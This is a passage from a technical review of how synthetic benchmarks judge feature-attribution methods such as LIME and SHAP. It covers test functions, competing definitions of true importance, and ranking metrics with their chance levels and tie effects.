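| Orange skin | x1² + x2² + x3² + x4² − 4 | x1 to x4 | 82% |
| Nonlinear additive | −100·sin(2·x1) + 2·abs(x2) + x3 + exp(−x4) | x1 to x4 | 99.6% |
| Switch | orange skin or nonlinear additive, depending on x1 | x1 and four others | 91% |

The last column follows from the formulas if the researcher draws each label at random with probability p. Even a perfect model of XOR would then be wrong in more than a third of rows, so a model needs a lot of data to learn XOR. If the researcher gives every row its more likely label, the noise disappears. Researchers should state which method they used. *Parameter Averaging for Feature Ranking* (Uçar and Hajiramezanali, 2022) gives the same formulas with the two labels swapped. Uçar and Hajiramezanali probably gave each row its more likely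 label, because most of their models exceed 95% accuracy on the switch function, which random labels would not allow.

Only XOR and the switch contain interactions in the log-odds. XOR and orange skin are also symmetric in their active variables, so they can test whether an explainer finds the right variables but not whether it ranks them correctly.

#### One variable dominates the nonlinear additive function

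The nonlinear additive function appears to have four active variables of different importance. Because the terms are independent, their variances add. The average of sin²(2·x1) is (1 − e⁻⁸)/2, and multiplying by 100² gives the x1 term a variance of 4,998. The other three variances are 4·(1 − 2/π), 1 and e² − e.

| Term | Variance | Share | Share if the 100 were a 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −100·sin(2·x1) | 4,998 | 99.86% | 22% |
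| 2·abs(x2) | 1.45 | 0.03% | 16% |
| x3 | 1.00 | 0.02% | 11% |
| exp(−x4) | 4.67 | 0.09% | 51% |

Chen and colleagues seem to have introduced the coefficient of 100 by accident when they adapted the function. They say that they modified three of their functions from an earlier paper on variable selection, *Kernel Feature Selection via Conditional Covariance Minimization* (Chen, Wainwright and colleagues, 2017), where the coefficient of the sine is −2. If the newer formula had a 2 in place of the 100, all four variables would matter and x4 would rank first.

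With the coefficient of 100, x1 carries about 99.9% of the variance, but Chen and colleagues score each explainer by the median rank it gives the active variables, which counts all four equally. An explainer therefore has to pick out three variables that hardly affect the outcome. x3 typically contributes about 1.4% as much as x1, so a sampling error of that size in the scores could push a null variable above it. The difference is even greater for probabilities. In a row where the sine term equals 50, ordinary changes in x2, x3 and x4 leave the probability at 1 to many decimal places. An explainer that gave these three variables scores near zero would describe the model correctly but could still do badly on the benchmark.

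The fitted model may not have learned the three small terms. Chen and colleagues infer from their neural network's error rate that it captured the important variables and ignored the rest. But the sign of the sine term alone predicts the label correctly in about 99% of rows, so the network could have a low error rate without using x2, x3 or x4.

Some models do learn the small terms. Uçar and Hajiramezanali trained a random forest and a gradient-boosted model, which adds up many small decision trees, on 10,000 rows. They then measured how much shuffling each column harmed the predictions. In both models, x1 had the largest effect, followed by x4, x3 and x2. This order matches the variance shares except for x2 and x3, whose shares are almost equal. The small terms are therefore detectable, but a benchmark should not treat missing one of them as equivalent to missing x1.

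#### The switch function has two versions of the truth

In the switch function, x1 comes with equal probability from a normal distribution centred on 3 or one centred on −3. Chen and colleagues first say that rows from the distribution centred on 3 use x2 to x5 in the orange-skin formula, while the others use x6 to x9 in the nonlinear additive formula. Later in the same section they say the reverse, listing x1 to x5 as the active variables for rows from the distribution centred on −3. Anyone who followed one description to generate the data and the other to list the active variables would score every row against the wrong variables.

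Uçar and Hajiramezanali number the columns differently again. Their switch is x10, the two groups are x1 to x4 and x5 to x8, and x9 is null, so "x1" refers to different variables in the two papers. The half that uses the nonlinear additive formula also keeps the coefficient of 100, so one of its four variables dominates.

In a row where the switch variable x1 is 3, a small change in x1 almost never changes which formula applies, so its local slope is practically zero. LIME with a narrow neighbourhood and no bins would therefore give x1 almost no credit. SHAP can give it a good deal of credit, because it replaces x1 with values from a background sample, which selects the other formula about half the time. The benchmark counts x1 as active in every row, so it favours SHAP's definition of importance here.

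### Additive on which scale?

Orange skin often appears in benchmarks as a hard nonlinear case, but its log-odds are a plain sum of squares, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. It contains interactions only in the probabilities. Take x3 = x4 = 1 and let x1 and x2 each be 0 or 2:

| x1 | x2 | Log-odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −2 | 0.119 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0.881 |
| 0 | 2 | 2 | 0.881 |
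| 2 | 2 | 6 | 0.998 |

Raising x2 from 0 to 2 always adds 4 to the log-odds. It adds 0.762 to the probability when x1 is 0 but only 0.117 when x1 is 2, because the probability is already close to its maximum. The four-corner test gives 6 − 2 − 2 − 2 = 0 for the log-odds and 0.998 − 0.881 − 0.881 + 0.119 = −0.645 for the probabilities. The function being explained is therefore additive if the explainer is applied to the model's log-odds, but has interactions if it is applied to the probabilities.

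How the labels are generated also matters. If every row is given its more likely label, the outcome depends only on whether the sum of squares exceeds 4, and the true function is a sharp step that is not additive on any scale. The earlier version of orange skin, from the 2017 paper, also contains real interactions. Its positive rows have a sum of squares between 9 and 16, so they form a shell around the centre, like the peel of an orange. Increasing x1² can move a row into or out of the shell, depending on the other three variables. Two papers that report results on "orange skin" can therefore be testing very different functions.

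Selbæk and Hammer chose to explain probabilities, although log-odds would seem the natural choice for functions that are additive on that scale. Tree ensembles often predict probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, whose log-odds are infinite, so the researcher has to cap them. On one dataset, 60% of predictions were at these extremes, and the cap largely determined the results. The estimated additive share of the model's variance was −2.11, but a share can't be negative. They advise anyone using log-odds to report how many predictions are at the extremes.

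### Adjusting the interaction and the correlation separately

Selbæk and Hammer built a family of functions with separate settings for interaction and correlation. An additive part A combines linear, sine, squared and S-shaped terms. An interaction part is H = x1·x2 + x3·x4 + 0.8·x5·x6. After putting both parts on the same scale, they combine them as

f = κ·(√(1 − τ)·A + √τ·H),

where κ fixes the overall spread and τ sets the amount of interaction. With independent inputs, τ is exactly the share of the variance that comes from interactions. They use values of τ from 0 to 0.75 with no correlation, then hold τ at 0.2 and raise the correlation between every pair of variables to 0.3, 0.6 and 0.85. Each dataset has 2,000 rows and eight variables.

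This design can show at what level of interaction a method begins to fail, which a single function can't. But it has two limitations as a ranking benchmark. When τ is between 0 and 1, all eight variables are active, so there is no null variable for an explainer to rank too high. In the yes-or-no versions, τ describes the log-odds, but the methods explain probabilities, so there is some interaction on the probability scale even when τ = 0.

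### A minimal set

Three functions are enough to separate the main causes of failure. Each takes ten standard normal inputs and returns a numerical outcome, so we don't have to choose between probabilities and log-odds.

| Role | Function | Variance from interactions | Visible one variable at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive control | 2·x1 + x2² + x3 | 0% | x1, x2, x3 |
| Pure interaction | 2·x1·x2 + x3·x4 | 100% | none |
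| Mixed | 2·x1·x2 + 0.5·x3 | 94% | x3 only |

If an explainer fails on the additive control, either the explainer or the fitted model has a problem unrelated to interactions. *A Simple Approach for Local and Global Variable Importance in Nonlinear Regression* (2023) includes such a control in a genetic simulation with 30 active variables, where two scenarios contain only additive effects and two add interactions. In the mixed function, a method that misses the interaction ranks x3 first, as in Goldstein's example.

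With these coefficients and independent inputs, the reference ranking for each function is also the same whether importance is measured by mean absolute SHAP, Shapley effects or the mean absolute coefficient from LIME without bins. In the control, the order is x1, x2, x3. In the pure interaction, x1 and x2 tie ahead of x3 and x4, and in the mixed function, x1 and x2 tie ahead of x3.

Each function should then be run a second time with a correlation of, say, 0.8 between x1 and x5, which appears in none of the formulas. This makes x5 a proxy for x1, while x6 to x10 remain null. In the control, x5 alone now explains 37% of the variance, more than the active variable x2 does. In the pure interaction, x5 still explains nothing alone, but it helps predict the output once x2 is known. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen show, for a single product, that such a proxy can receive Shapley credit even though it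 is not in the formula. They also show that the proxy reduces what the variable it is correlated with adds beyond all the others, but does not change what the other variable in the product adds. In this example, the amount x1 adds falls to 36% of its original value, and the amount x2 adds stays the same.

Correlating x1 with x2 instead would let each predict part of the product alone, so that test belongs in a separate run. Selbæk and Hammer use noise with a standard deviation equal to 30% of the signal's, so a perfect model can still explain about 92% of the variance in the outcome.

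## Deciding what the correct ranking is

With the coefficients in the minimal set above, several definitions of importance give the same ranking. For most functions they give different rankings, so the researcher has to choose a definition, and that choice can determine which explainer scores best.

### The true function or the fitted model

Suppose the outcome is x1·x2 plus noise, with independent inputs centred on zero, and the researcher fits a linear regression. The fitted slopes will be close to zero, so LIME and SHAP will both give the two variables scores near zero. Those scores describe the regression accurately, even though both variables matter in the true function. Whether the explainers have failed therefore depends on whether the benchmark bases the correct ranking on the fitted model or the true function.

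Miró-Nicolau and colleagues choose the fitted model. In their view, an explainer should report what the model uses, even if the model relies on a spurious correlation. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen choose the population from which the data come, and split the total error of an importance score into two parts:

(true importance − importance in the fitted model) + (importance in the fitted model − estimated importance).

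They call the first part model error and the second estimation error. A better explainer can reduce only estimation error. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen measure the total, which suits their comparison of models but would not show whether an explainer caused the error.

*The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations, and How to Tackle it* (2023) illustrates the difficulty with a neural network whose decision surface does not match the importance scores taken from the generator of its training data. One remedy is to set the network's weights by hand so that it computes the generator's formula exactly. Another is to score only the rows that the model classifies correctly, as Katakam (2026) does in *AGOP-IxG*. The second remedy is weaker because a model can get a label right without using all the right variables. In the nonlinear additive function, for example, it could do so using the sine term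 alone.

An auditor who wants to know what a deployed model does needs a ranking that is correct for the fitted model. But many people use explainers to learn about the world. Ragodos, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, reviewed 150 business papers that used SHAP or LIME to explain a model. They found that 42% drew conclusions about the data, for example that a variable raises the outcome or matters more than another. Another 15% used wording that readers could take that way.

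Ragodos and colleagues then tested whether such conclusions are justified. They simulated loan applications from a linear formula, trained a neural network on them, and compared the explainers' scores with the formula's coefficients. SHAP did no better than random scores at recovering the signs or order of the coefficients.

Much of this failure comes from treating the order of the coefficients as the correct ranking. For a linear function with independent inputs, the SHAP score of xj is its coefficient times the distance of xj from its mean. For example, if the function is 2·x1 + x2 and both means are zero, the row (0.1, 3) has SHAP scores of 0.2 and 3, which reverses the order of the coefficients. SHAP would therefore fail to recover that order even if the model were perfect. When Ragodos and colleagues divided each SHAP score by the variable's distance from its mean, the average rank correlation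 with the coefficients rose from near 0 to about 0.6. The criticism of the business papers still applies, because they read the undivided scores as effects in the data.

### Four targets for a global ranking

If the true function is the authority, the next choice is what "important" means. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen give four definitions, all based on how well the best possible model could predict. Let v(S) be the reduction in expected prediction error when that model knows the variables in S instead of none. For squared error, v(S) = Var(E[Y | X_S]), the same worth that Shapley effects use. With N for the set of all variables, the importance of variable j is:

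- Structural: 1 if E[Y | X] cannot be computed without xj, and 0 otherwise.
- Marginal: v({j}), the value of xj on its own.
- Conditional: v(N) − v(N \ {j}), what xj adds when all the others are known.
- Shapley: the Shapley value of j with v as the value function, which is what xj adds on average over all orders.

Marginal and conditional importance are related to the Sobol indices. With independent inputs and no noise, marginal importance divided by the variance of the outcome is the first-order index, and conditional importance divided by the same variance is the total index. Despite their names, these two importance measures have nothing to do with the marginal and conditional replacement of unknown values. Under squared error, structural importance equals 1 exactly when conditional importance is above zero, so it adds no new quantity.

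The three numerical targets are equal for an additive function of independent inputs but can differ otherwise. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen match each definition of importance to a decision. Structural importance is for deciding whether a variable belongs in the signal at all. Marginal importance is for judging how much a single cheap measurement would predict, and conditional importance is for deciding whether to pay for one more measurement. Shapley importance is for dividing credit among correlated measurements of the same thing.

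They also pair each numerical target with a measure that approaches it as the model improves. The measure for marginal importance comes from refitting the model with xj alone, the one for conditional importance comes from refitting it without xj, and the one for Shapley importance is SAGE with conditional replacement. Mean absolute SHAP is not paired with any of these targets, because it is calculated without the true outcomes.

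### A product and a proxy

The product with a proxy that Yasenov and Adams-Cohen use, mentioned above, shows how far the definitions disagree. Z, W and U are independent standard normal variables, and the outcome is Y = Z·W plus noise. The data table contains Z, W and a proxy for Z,

Q = ρ·Z + √(1 − ρ²)·U,

whose correlation with Z is ρ. The value of every subset follows from the best prediction it allows.

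| Known variables | Best prediction of Y | v |
|---|---|---|
| any one variable | 0 | 0 |
| Z and Q | 0 | 0 |
| W and Q | ρ·Q·W | ρ² |
| Z and W | Z·W | 1 |
| all three | Z·W | 1 |

In the third row, the best guess for Z is ρ·Q, so Q and W together predict part of the product. Substituting these values into the definitions gives:

| Variable | Structural | Marginal | Conditional | Shapley | Shapley if ρ = 0.8 |
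|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Z | 1 | 0 | 1 − ρ² | 1/2 − ρ²/3 | 0.29 |
| W | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1/2 + ρ²/6 | 0.61 |
| Q | 0 | 0 | 0 | ρ²/6 | 0.11 |

Marginal importance ties all three variables at zero. Conditional importance ranks W above Z, although the formula treats them alike, because Q can partly replace Z, but no variable can replace W. Shapley importance gives the proxy, Q, a score of ρ²/6, because Q adds ρ² in one of the six possible orders (W, Q, Z) and nothing in the other five. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen stress that this credit is not an error, since Shapley importance is meant to divide overlapping information among the variables.

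It becomes an error if the benchmark scores it against a different target. Suppose the outcome also contains 0.3·V, where V is an independent standard normal variable. V has an importance of 0.09 under all three numerical definitions. With ρ = 0.8, the Shapley ranking is W, Z, Q, V, so the proxy Q ranks above V, which is in the formula. A method that recovered Shapley importance perfectly would lose a point in a benchmark that checked whether the top three were the three active variables. The marginal ranking would put V first and tie the rest.

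If Q is an exact copy of Z (ρ = 1), a model can use either one, so neither is indispensable and both have a structural importance of 0, even though Z is in the formula. A benchmark with duplicated columns therefore has to distinguish variables that appear in the formula from variables that are structurally important.

### Variables that help without predicting

Should a variable get credit if it is unrelated to the outcome but improves the prediction? In *Explainable AI needs formalization*, Haufe, Wilming and colleagues (2024) give an example in which X1 = Y − X2 and X2 is independent of Y. Since X1 + X2 equals Y, the best model needs X2, but only to remove its effect on X1. Statisticians call a variable like X2 a suppressor. In a medical version, a disease depends on blood pressure and not on age, but normal blood pressure rises with age, so a good model uses age to correct the reading.

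If Y and X2 are normally distributed with variance 1, X2 has a marginal importance of 0, a conditional importance of 1/2 and a Shapley importance of 1/4. LIME and SHAP can also give credit to suppressors such as X2. Haufe and colleagues object that a doctor who saw a high score for age would wrongly conclude that age was a risk factor. They propose that a method should score a variable above zero only if the variable is statistically associated with the outcome, and they consider this necessary for using explanations to check models or make scientific discoveries.

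The condition guards against that misreading, but it is a poor reference for a benchmark with interactions. In the XOR function, whose log-odds are x1·x2, the label is independent of each variable on its own, because the product is equally likely to be positive or negative whatever that variable's value. Any method that met the condition would have to give both active variables a score of zero. Haufe and colleagues mention finding the variables in a complex interaction as one of the hopes for explainers, but a method that met their condition could not do that here.

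### Four targets for a single prediction

Local scores should be checked against the correct ranking for the same row. The four definitions of that ranking in use give three different answers for the earlier example, in which the function is x1·x2, the inputs average zero, and the row has x1 = 3 and x2 = 0.5.

| Local truth | x1 | x2 | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in output when the variable falls by 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.03 | x2 first |
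| Gradient times input | 1.5 | 1.5 | tie |
| Exact Shapley values | 0.75 | 0.75 | tie |
| Set to zero in a fixed order, x1 first | 1.5 | 0 | x1 first |

#### A one-step decrease

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues divide the range of each variable, from 0 to 1, into 100 steps. The true importance of a variable is the fall in the fitted model's output when that variable goes down by one step. They trained a neural network on three variables, with a positive label whenever

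0.5·sin(πx1/2) + 0.25·sin(πx2/2) + 0.125·sin(πx3/2) > 0.6.

The network classified almost perfectly. The study then compared six explainers with the truth, using a similarity score where 1 is a perfect match. The plain gradient (the model's slope for each variable) scored 0.980, Kernel SHAP scored 0.601, and LIME came last with 0.560.

The gradient's success is weak evidence that it ranks variables well, because this test compares it with something close to itself. The correct ranking here is based on the change over one small step, which is almost exactly the slope times the length of the step.

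LIME and Kernel SHAP answered a different question, because the study ran both with a replacement value of zero. They estimate what a variable contributes by having its present value instead of 0, which can be a long way from one step. The difference shows even in the sum of sines, before the threshold turns it into a label. Take the row (1, 0.2, 0.2):

| Variable | Fall in the sum after one step down | Fall in the sum after setting the variable to 0 |
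|---|---|---|
| x1 | 0.00006 | 0.500 |
| x2 | 0.0037 | 0.077 |
| x3 | 0.0019 | 0.039 |

The sine curve is flat at x1 = 1, so decreasing x1 by one step barely changes the sum, although x1 supplies most of it. The one-step truth therefore ranks x1 last. Because the sum is additive, exact Shapley values with a zero baseline equal the last column, and so do LIME's coefficients if LIME uses no regularisation. Both explainers would rank x1 first, which is correct when importance is measured against a zero baseline. The scores of 0.601 and 0.560 therefore mix real errors with a difference in definition, and the study provides no way to separate the two. The scores do show that zero-baseline attributions are a poor guide to the effect of a small decrease.

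#### Gradient times input

Katakam uses the true function instead. Each of three tasks has 20 variables and three classes, and each class has its own score. In the interaction task, numbering the variables from 1, the scores are

- x1·x2 + x3 for the first class,
- x4·x5 + x6 for the second,
- x1·x4 + x2·x5 for the third.

Each row's label is the class with the highest score after adding noise. To calculate a variable's true importance in a row, the slope of the relevant class's score with respect to that variable is multiplied by the variable's value. The absolute value of this product is then divided by the total across all variables. The linear task uses the variable's distance from its mean instead of its value. Katakam trained a neural network on each task and averaged the rank correlations with the true importances over four repetitions.

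| Explainer | Linear | Sparse nonlinear | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.696 | 0.358 | 0.230 |
| SHAP | 0.642 | 0.511 | 0.466 |
| Gradient times input, on the fitted network | 0.521 | 0.400 | 0.431 |
| AGOP-IxG, Katakam's own method | 0.707 | 0.516 | 0.534 |

LIME does better than SHAP on the linear task and much worse on the other two. On the interaction task, it also gives 63% of its total score to variables that should get none, compared with 50% for SHAP.

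The ground truth has a flaw that limits how well any method can score. The labels depend only on which of the three class scores is highest, so adding 5·x10 to all three would leave every label unchanged. No network could learn the difference from the data, yet x10 would then get much of the credit in the ground truth. For the same reason, x4 gets no credit in a row of the first class, although a low value of x4·x5 helps that class to win. A perfect explanation of a perfect classifier could therefore have a correlation below 1 with the ground truth, so the order of the methods is more informative than the size of their correlations.

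#### Exact Shapley values

A researcher who knows the formula and the input distribution can compute exact Shapley values for the true function. Recent studies more often compute them for a fitted model. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) computes its reference values for tabular data by running Tree SHAP on boosted trees, with marginal replacement from 50 background rows. In a benchmark in *QuadraSHAP* (2026), all the methods explain the same model with the same value function, so they estimate the same values and differ only in accuracy and the computation they require.

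That is a sound way to compare two Shapley estimators, but it can't fairly compare SHAP with LIME, because SHAP would match the truth exactly with enough samples, while LIME without bins would rank x2 first in the row (3, 0.5) however many samples it used.

Exact Shapley values also depend on the choice of value function, as *The many Shapley values for model explanation* (2019) points out. For tabular data, *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends Tree SHAP with marginal replacement as the default, and also discussing the conditional version when the correlation reflects a meaningful relation between columns. Some reference values are only approximate. *ExplainerPFN* (2026), which trains a network to predict Shapley values, calculates its "ground truth" with several approximation methods.

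#### Networks built by hand

*XAI-Units* avoids model error by setting the weights of its networks by hand. In its interaction test, each variable x has a partner c that is either 0 or 1. The weight of x is w1 when c is 0 and w2 when c is 1. The test sets x to zero and then c, always in that order, and defines the true importance of each as the fall in output at its step.

Suppose w1 = 1, w2 = 3, x = 2 and c = 1, so the output is 6. Setting x to zero first removes all 6, and setting c to zero then changes nothing, so the ground truth is 6 for x and 0 for c. The ground truth for c is 0 in every row, although here setting c alone to zero would cut the output from 6 to 2. The Shapley value averages over both orders and gives 4 to x and 2 to c, so an exact Shapley calculation on a perfect model would count as wrong.

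The results support this. On the hand-built interaction networks, a method that estimates Shapley values by sampling random orders had a mean squared error of 0.073. LIME had an error of 0.090 or 0.099, depending on the regression it used, and Kernel SHAP had 0.128. Gradient times input had no error because it multiplies x by its current weight, which gives the true value. The spread over five trials was nearly as large as the errors, so the order of LIME and the two SHAP-type methods is uncertain.

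In a second test, c cancels the effect of x, and the fixed order is reversed so that c goes first. The error was 0.175 for gradient times input, 0.092 or 0.179 for LIME, 0.055 for the sampling method and 0.470 for Kernel SHAP. The large gap between the sampling method and Kernel SHAP probably comes from Kernel SHAP's approximation. Both methods estimate Shapley values, so the definition of the ground truth can't explain a gap of that size.

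### When the truth resembles a method

Each of these local ground truths is close to some method's definition of importance. The one-step decrease is nearly a gradient, and SHAP estimates exact Shapley values. Choosing one of them without a separate reason partly decides the benchmark's result in advance.

In *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) prove that eight popular methods, including LIME, Kernel SHAP and plain gradients, all fit a linear model to the function near a row. The methods differ in which altered copies of the row they use and how they measure the error of the fit. They also prove what they call a no-free-lunch theorem: if an explanation fits well on one set of copies, there is always another set on which its worst error is at least d, the smallest worst-case error that any linear model could achieve over all inputs. For a linear function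 d is zero, so the theorem sets no minimum above zero, but for a function with interactions d is positive.

Han and colleagues also tested this on two neural networks trained on real data, one to predict life expectancy and one to predict loan repayment. They altered the variables that each method ranked lowest and checked how little the prediction changed. When they set these variables to zero, LIME, Kernel SHAP and gradient times input did best. When they added a little random noise instead, plain gradients and a smoothed version of them did best. The models and explanations were the same in both tests, so which methods did best depended on how the variables were altered. Plain gradients also did best with the one-step decrease, which is another small alteration.

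But a method doesn't always score best when true importance is defined by the same formula. Katakam defines true importance as gradient times input, yet the method of that name trailed SHAP on all three tasks. The definition uses the slopes of the true function, while the method uses the slopes of a fitted network, which can be much noisier. AGOP-IxG, which is the same method with a filter that removes some of this noise, had the highest rank correlation on every task. Defining importance from the true function therefore gives the matching method less of an advantage than defining it from the fitted model, because the model's errors still affect the method's results.

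Haufe and colleagues object that Ribeiro and colleagues never say which variables LIME should highlight, so importance is defined as whatever LIME computes. Under that definition, LIME can be wrong only through sampling noise, and a benchmark has no independent ranking to compare it with.

### Whether a stated purpose settles the matter

A natural reply is that the target should depend on the purpose of the explanation. A method that resembles the target then has an advantage because it suits that purpose. *Position* (2026), a paper on the foundations of explainability, notes that there is no agreed formal definition of a variable-based explanation and asks researchers to state the concrete problem they want to solve. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, similarly argue that the right value function for Shapley values depends on the application,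 and find that different ones work better for credit risk and for biological discovery.

The reply is right that no target is correct for every use. How much the reply helps in comparing LIME and SHAP depends on the purpose of the comparison.

The one-step target is justified if the purpose is to tell a loan applicant which small change would most improve a score, but the explainers are then unnecessary. With three variables, calculating the one-step truth directly takes four evaluations of the model, one for the row and one for each variable. In the study by Miró-Nicolau and colleagues, Kernel SHAP used 25 samples and LIME used 1,500, and both were less accurate than the direct calculation. This fits Bilodeau and colleagues' argument for querying the model directly.

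If the purpose is to divide the difference between a prediction and the average prediction fairly among the variables, the Shapley value is a reasonable target. Computing it exactly is slow when there are many variables, so it is worth comparing estimators. But LIME doesn't belong in that comparison, because it isn't designed to estimate Shapley values.

A third purpose is to find out which variables matter in the process that produced the data, as many of the business papers tried to do. The comparison is least circular here because the correct ranking comes from the true function, not from LIME or SHAP, and outside a simulation nobody can obtain it by querying a model. Both methods can fail this test, and it covers a task people actually use them for. However, model error counts against the explainer, so the benchmark should also report how accurate the model was.

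Every target in this section gives a null variable zero importance when computed on the true function. Crediting a null variable is therefore an error whatever the ranking is for, whether the explainer or the fitted model caused it. Crediting a proxy is an error under structural, conditional and most local targets but can be correct under marginal or Shapley importance, so a benchmark should count these two kinds of credit separately.

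## Scoring a ranking against the truth and against another method

After choosing a reference ranking, the researcher has to score how close each explainer's ranking is to it. Many measures are in use, and the choice of measure can change which of two rankings scores better, as a small example shows.

| | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True importance | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
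| True rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Rank from method 1 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 6 |
| Rank from method 2 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 6 |

Each method wrongly swaps two pairs of neighbours. Method 1 swaps B with C and D with E, and Method 2 swaps A with B and C with D.

### Finding the right variables

Let T be the set of variables that should rank highest and P the k variables that the method ranks highest. Three common measures count the overlap:

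- Precision at k: |P ∩ T| / k, the share of the method's picks that are correct.
- Recall: |P ∩ T| / |T|, the share of the correct variables that the method picks.
- F1: 2·|P ∩ T| / (|P| + |T|), which combines the two.

If P and T have the same size, precision, recall and F1 are equal. Yasenov and Adams-Cohen make the sizes equal by setting k to the number of variables that truly matter. Someone with real data wouldn't know that number, so the paper's F1 scores measure how well a method does when the number is given.

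Jaccard overlap, |P ∩ T| / |P ∪ T|, divides by the size of the combined set instead. *MCIR* (2026) subtracts it from 1 to measure how far two top-k lists differ. When the two sets are the same size and precision is p, Jaccard overlap equals p/(2 − p). The two measures therefore always put two single rankings in the same order, but their averages can give different orders. For example, precisions of 1 and 0.5 on two rows have a mean of 0.75, the same as precisions of 0.75 on both, but the mean Jaccard overlap is 0.67 in the first case and 0.60 in the second.

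In the example, the better method depends on k:

| k | Precision, method 1 | Precision, method 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A researcher who chose k after seeing this table could make either method win. The safest choice is to set k in advance to the number of active variables. Another option is to average over k, as *OpenXAI* (2022), a benchmark of explainers, does for measures based on changing the inputs. Averaging the five rows above gives 0.85 for method 1 and 0.73 for method 2, because a mistake at the top also counts at small values of k.

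The median rank of the active variables, which Chen and colleagues use, needs no cut-off. With m active variables, the best possible value is (m + 1)/2, or 2.5 for four. But the median of four ranks depends only on the middle two. If A to D are the active variables in the example, method 1 ranks them 1, 3, 2 and 5 and still gets a perfect 2.5, although it puts E ahead of D. In the nonlinear additive function, an explainer could rank x1, the dominant variable, last of the ten and still score 2.5, as long as x2, x3 and x4 came first.

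### Getting the order right

Spearman's rank correlation uses the difference Δj between the two ranks of each variable. With d variables and no ties, it is

ρ = 1 − 6·ΣΔj² / [d·(d² − 1)].

Kendall's correlation looks at pairs of variables instead. If the two rankings put C pairs in the same order and D pairs in opposite orders, then

τ = (C − D) / (C + D).

Pairwise agreement is C/(C + D), so without ties it equals (τ + 1)/2 and gives the same information as τ. Both correlations range from −1 for a reversed order to 1 for an identical one.

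These measures treat a swap at the top like a swap at the bottom. Normalised discounted cumulative gain (NDCG), which comes from research on search engines, gives the top more weight. *RankSHAP* (2024) defines the gain as

DCG = Σ relj / log₂(j + 1),

where relj is the true importance of the variable that the method puts in position j. Dividing by the DCG of the correct order gives NDCG. *AcME* (2021) used it on synthetic data to score Kernel SHAP and a faster method against the known coefficients of a linear formula.

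A stricter measure is exact-position agreement at k, the share of the first k positions that hold the correct variable.

| Measure | Method 1 | Method 2 | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 0.886 | 0.886 | tie |
| Kendall | 0.733 | 0.733 | tie |
| Pairwise agreement | 13/15 | 13/15 | tie |
| Median rank of A to D | 2.5 | 2.5 | tie |
| Precision at 4 | 0.75 | 1.00 | method 2 |
| Jaccard at 4 | 0.60 | 1.00 | method 2 |
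| Exact positions at 4 | 0.25 | 0 | method 1 |
| NDCG | 0.987 | 0.913 | method 1 |

NDCG is higher for method 1 because its mistakes lower the score less. It swaps B and C, which differ by only 0.05 in true importance, while method 2 swaps A and B, which differ by 0.15. Precision at 4 is higher for method 2 because both its swaps stay inside the top four. Method 1 is therefore better for finding the single most important variable, and method 2 is better for choosing four variables to keep and two to discard.

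### What guessing would score

A score is hard to interpret without knowing what a random ranking would get. On average, k variables chosen at random from d include a fraction k/d of the true top k. The expected pairwise agreement is 0.5, and the expected value of both correlations is 0. The expected median rank is (d + 1)/2, or 5.5 with ten variables.

NDCG has an especially high chance level. In the example, a random order scores 0.765 on average and a reversed one scores 0.570, so Method 2's score of 0.913 is only 0.148 above chance.

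Chance levels affect how some published scores should be interpreted. Katakam reports a precision of 0.367 for LIME on the interaction task, with k = 6 and 20 variables. A random ranking would average 0.30, so LIME did little better than guessing. SHAP scored 0.478.

Yasenov and Adams-Cohen provide a clearer case. One of their models, the elastic net (a linear regression that shrinks its coefficients), had a mean F1 of 0.365 on the products-only function when they measured importance by refitting without each variable. Guessing would average 0.35. It would score 0.3 in three quarters of the settings, where three in ten variables are active, and 0.5 in the rest, where they saved time by scoring only 30 of the 50 variables, 15 of them active. The elastic net had therefore learned almost nothing about which variables mattered, as one would expect of a linear model fitted to products.

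To compare scores with different chance levels, a researcher can rescale them as (score − chance)/(1 − chance), so that random guessing scores 0 and a perfect ranking scores 1. LIME's 0.367 then becomes 0.10 and SHAP's 0.478 becomes 0.25.

The average is not enough to judge a ranking when there are few variables, because a lucky guess is then quite likely. A random order of six variables has a 1 in 60 chance of reaching a Spearman correlation of 0.886 or more, and a random order of three has a 1 in 6 chance of being perfect. A single ranking of three active variables is weak evidence, so the researcher should repeat the test on many datasets.

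### Ties

Ties are common in synthetic benchmarks, both between variables that enter a formula symmetrically and among null variables. The usual solution is to give tied variables the average of the ranks they occupy. Spearman's correlation is then the ordinary (Pearson) correlation between the two lists of ranks, and the short formula above no longer holds. Kendall's correlation has a corrected version, which *MCIR* uses:

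τb = (C − D) / √[(N − T1)·(N − T2)],

where N is the number of pairs and T1 and T2 are the numbers of tied pairs in each ranking.

Even with the correction, a method can't reach a correlation of 1 with a truth that contains ties, because an explainer's scores contain noise and almost never tie exactly. In Katakam's interaction task, only three or four of the 20 variables have any true importance in a given row, and the rest tie at zero. An explainer that ranked the important variables first, in perfect order, and the others behind them in any order would have a Spearman correlation with the truth of only 0.62 with three important variables and 0.70 with four. SHAP's published 0.466 on this task is therefore closer to the best attainable score than it appears. On the linear task, where five variables matter, the limit is 0.76, and LIME reached 0.696.

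Precision has a similar upper limit there. With k = 6, the true top six must include two or three variables of zero importance, which the software picks by breaking ties. If its picks are unrelated to the explainer's scores, even an explainer that finds every important variable will have an average precision of only about 0.59 to 0.71. SHAP's 0.478 is then roughly halfway between guessing and the best attainable score.

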